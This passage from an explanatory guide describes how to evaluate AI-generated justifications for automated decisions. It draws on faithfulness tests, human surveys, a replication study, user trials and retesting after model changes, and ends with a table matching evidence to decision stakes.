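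The gains are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they first appear. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. These replacements produced 88% to 95% of the original gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the first model's reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which any competent model could supply. The models' own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so they seem to contain some information about the model that other models lack.

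Mayne and colleagues mostly used ordinary records with a few details each, much like expense claims. A justification may help employees predict routine decisions but not unusual ones, where they need it most.

Explanations may help people much less than they help models. When the 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's study saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, even if the predictions were independent. Language models doing the same task gained 15 to 31 points on average. The invented developer should therefore use employees for this test, and should treat a large rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy as a warning.

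### A survey and faithfulness tests side by side

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* used a survey and faithfulness tests to study quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model takes fewer resources to run. In the survey, 48 participants each rated 15 explanations for trustworthiness and coherence. For the faithfulness test, the researchers added misleading patterns to sample questions, as Turpin and colleagues had done, and counted how many explanations passed.

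The participants generally preferred explanations from the uncompressed models. On average, compression reduced faithfulness by less than 4%. But the average hid a collapse in one model:

| Model | Trustworthiness rating (1 to 5) | Explanations that passed the faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, uncompressed | 3.38 | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 8-bit (GPTQ) | 2.97 | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, uncompressed | Not in the survey | 90.0% |
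| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit (GPTQ) | Not in the survey | 41.8% |

The larger model received a lower rating after compression, but its explanations were no less faithful. The difference in ratings could be due to chance, since each average comes from only about 30 ratings if the researchers divided them evenly.

The researchers left the smaller model out of the survey because it performed poorly, so participants never saw its explanations. If they had, they might not have noticed anything wrong. Two automatic measures of the explanations' quality barely changed after the same 4-bit compression, with one going from −6.52 to −6.59 and the other staying at −0.25.

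A second faithfulness measure moved in the opposite direction. It compares the parts of the input that influenced the model's answer with those that influenced its explanation. For the smaller model, it rose from .819 to .895 after compression, on a scale from −1 to 1. The two measures test different things, so both results may be correct, but a developer who had used only the second would have reported an improvement. When two tests give such different results, the developer should read some of the explanations that failed.

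The researchers recommend checking explanations in each intended use before deploying a compressed model. This is good advice, because no one could have predicted the collapse from the 4-bit method alone. The same method left the 72B model's faithfulness score almost unchanged.

### Repeating the survey

If version A passes these tests, the developer should repeat the survey before announcing that employees prefer it. In the ReproHum project, research groups repeat earlier studies that used human judges. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a 2020 study of explanations for fact-checks.

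Three people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims by how well they covered the important points. A journalist or fact-checker had written one explanation, and two versions of a computer system had produced the others. One version had learned to produce explanations and judge claims at the same time, and the other had learned the two tasks separately. A lower average rank is better:

| | Human explanation | Learned together | Learned separately |
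|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters, same 40 claims | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.88 |
| New raters | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 |

Both studies ranked the two systems in the same order, with an almost identical gap between them. Individual raters still disagreed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .26 in the original study and .35 in the repetition. One of the new raters preferred the better system's explanations to the human ones. The average ranks of the individual explanations in the two studies correlated at .54. This is better evidence that the studies agree than the order of the systems alone, because three new raters would all favour the same system as before one time in eight by chance.

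Loakman and Lin successfully repeated the comparison, but their new raters judged the same 40 claims, so the repetition cannot show whether the result holds for other claims. The new raters were also doctoral students with experience of fact-checking, much like the original raters, and ordinary newspaper readers might rank the explanations differently.

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), part of the wider project, Belz, Thomson and colleagues report that only 13% of the papers they considered had enough obtainable information and low enough barriers to be repeated. They also found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected.

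The developer in the hypothetical example should repeat the study with 24 new employees and new claims, keeping the same questions and exclusion rules. The second result does not have to be statistically significant to agree with the first. For example, if the new panel votes 14 to 10 for version A, that is 58%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 76%. This is compatible with both the original 75% and no preference.

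Combining the panels gives 32 votes out of 48, or 67%, with an interval from 53% to 78%. This share is probably still too high if the developer repeated the survey only because the first vote was significant, since significant results from small panels tend to overestimate the effect. The report should give each panel's vote as well as the total. If the decision depends on whether the true share is above 65%, the developer needs a larger panel.

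### A trial on real claims

A system can perform well by itself and still fail to help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) showed this for medical advice in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and a comparison group used whatever sources they liked.

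| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the comparison group. Some left out details that the model needed, and some did not act on a correct suggestion. The situations were invented, so the participants were not ill or worried about themselves, and newer models may ask better questions. But nobody could have predicted this result from the models' scores alone.

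A company running a trial with real users also needs to choose the right comparison. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to review real online payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data. A model's risk score was then added, followed by a list of the six details that had contributed most to the score. Three methods produced these lists.

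| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 seconds |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5% to 59.7% | 43 to 50 seconds |

The analysts were faster than they were with no model, but no more accurate. A developer who had compared only the last two rows would have reported that explanations improved accuracy by 6 to 9 points. Of the three methods, the one the analysts rated most favourably had the lowest accuracy, though the differences in accuracy between methods could easily be due to chance.

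The study is too small to settle whether the score harmed the analysts' decisions. The 11-point drop had a p-value of .08, which counted as significant only because Jesus and colleagues had set the threshold at .10. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. The model was uncertain about all the payments in the study, so the score may be more helpful on others. A company running its own trial should assign the conditions at random.

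The invented company could randomly divide its employees into two groups for three months. When the system refuses a claim, one group sees the decision with version A's justification, and the other sees only the decision. Everyone can appeal in the same way. Finance reviews every refusal without knowing who saw a justification, and pays any employee whose claim the system wrongly refused, whether or not they appealed.

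The main outcome is the share of wrongful refusals that employees appeal. The company should also count needless appeals and the time they take. If the system makes 3,000 refusals and 150 are wrong, each group will have about 75 of them. That gives roughly 70% power to detect a rise in the appeal rate from 30% to 50%, and much less to detect a smaller one. If finance cannot review 3,000 refusals, it can review a random sample, but the trial will take longer.

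This trial tests the justifications. To find out whether it should use the system at all, the company needs to compare errors, delays and costs with those for another group of claims that finance decides without the system.

### Testing again after a change

The results apply to the system that the company tested. The collapse in the compressed Qwen model shows how much one technical change can matter. A newer version may also be better. In the donation test by Betley and colleagues, Qwen3.6 was much less biased than Qwen3.5. The developer can't know which way a change will go without repeating the tests, but does not have to repeat all of them every time:

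| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, including a compressed version of the same one | Accuracy, faithfulness tests, and the test of whether employees catch wrong decisions |
| The prompt or the layout of the justification | Faithfulness tests, and a small survey if the text looks different to readers |
| The expense rule | Accuracy on claims with new correct answers, and tests of the reasons affected by the new rule |
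| The users, for example after the company buys a foreign firm | The survey, the test with wrong decisions, and a trial if the new users will rely on the system in a different way |
| Nothing, as far as the company knows | A monthly sample of claims, because a supplier may update its model without telling customers |

The faithfulness tests are easy to automate, so the developer can run them on a fixed set of altered claims before every release. The developer should also add new claims regularly and hide some from the people who write the prompts. Otherwise, those people may gradually adjust the system to the test without making it more faithful on other claims.

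A small set of explanations is enough to detect a large drop in quality. If 18 of 20 explanations passed before an update and only eight pass afterwards, the developer should stop the release. But to have 80% power to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 85%, the developer needs about 680 explanations from each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions handle the same claims.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

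A company needs a three-month trial before it relies on employees to catch serious mistakes, but not to choose between two wordings. In either case, it should decide which results would stop the project before it sees any, because people who have spent six months on a system can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

The limits should be specific enough to test. No test can prove that a system follows the principle "The department must not affect decisions", even though the principle is a good one. The invented company could instead require good evidence that changing the department alters fewer than 1% of decisions. That would take about 300 randomly chosen claims, each run enough times to rule out ordinary variation, with no decision changing when the department does.

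Every report should identify the model, the prompt and the test dates, and include the questions, the instructions and all the results, even the unfavourable ones. Loakman and Lin published a standard datasheet with the details of their procedure. They could compare the two sets of raters on the same 40 claims only because the original researchers had shared their raw data. In that data, some people had rated about 80 items and others 39. A developer who can't publish employees' answers can still publish the counts for each item.

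The table gives a reasonable minimum for different decisions. Each row also requires the evidence and disclosures in the rows above it.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Results that should stop it | What the report must also disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two wordings that are easy to change back | A small panel's votes and comments | Several readers misunderstand what to do next | How many people and items there were, and how the developer chose them |
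| Announce that employees prefer one version | A random panel of a size fixed in advance, and a repetition with new people and claims | The combined result is compatible with no preference | Invitations, refusals, exclusions, and the result of each survey with its interval |
| Show justifications with routine decisions that staff can easily reverse | The system's error rate, faithfulness tests, and a test with right and wrong decisions | An irrelevant detail changes decisions, stated reasons often prove false, or people catch fewer mistakes with the justification | Every feature tested, the number of runs, and separate results for right and wrong decisions |
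| Rely on users to catch mistakes that cost them money | A randomised trial on real cases, including a comparison without the system | Users leave most wrongful decisions unchallenged, or one group suffers many more of them | The trial plan, the harm to participants, and how the company put it right |
| Use the system in decisions about health, liberty or someone's job | A larger trial in the place of use, run by people independent of the developer, and continued monitoring | The system does worse than existing practice, or makes a serious error that nobody can explain or prevent | Who paid for the tests, who can halt the system, and every serious error found after launch |
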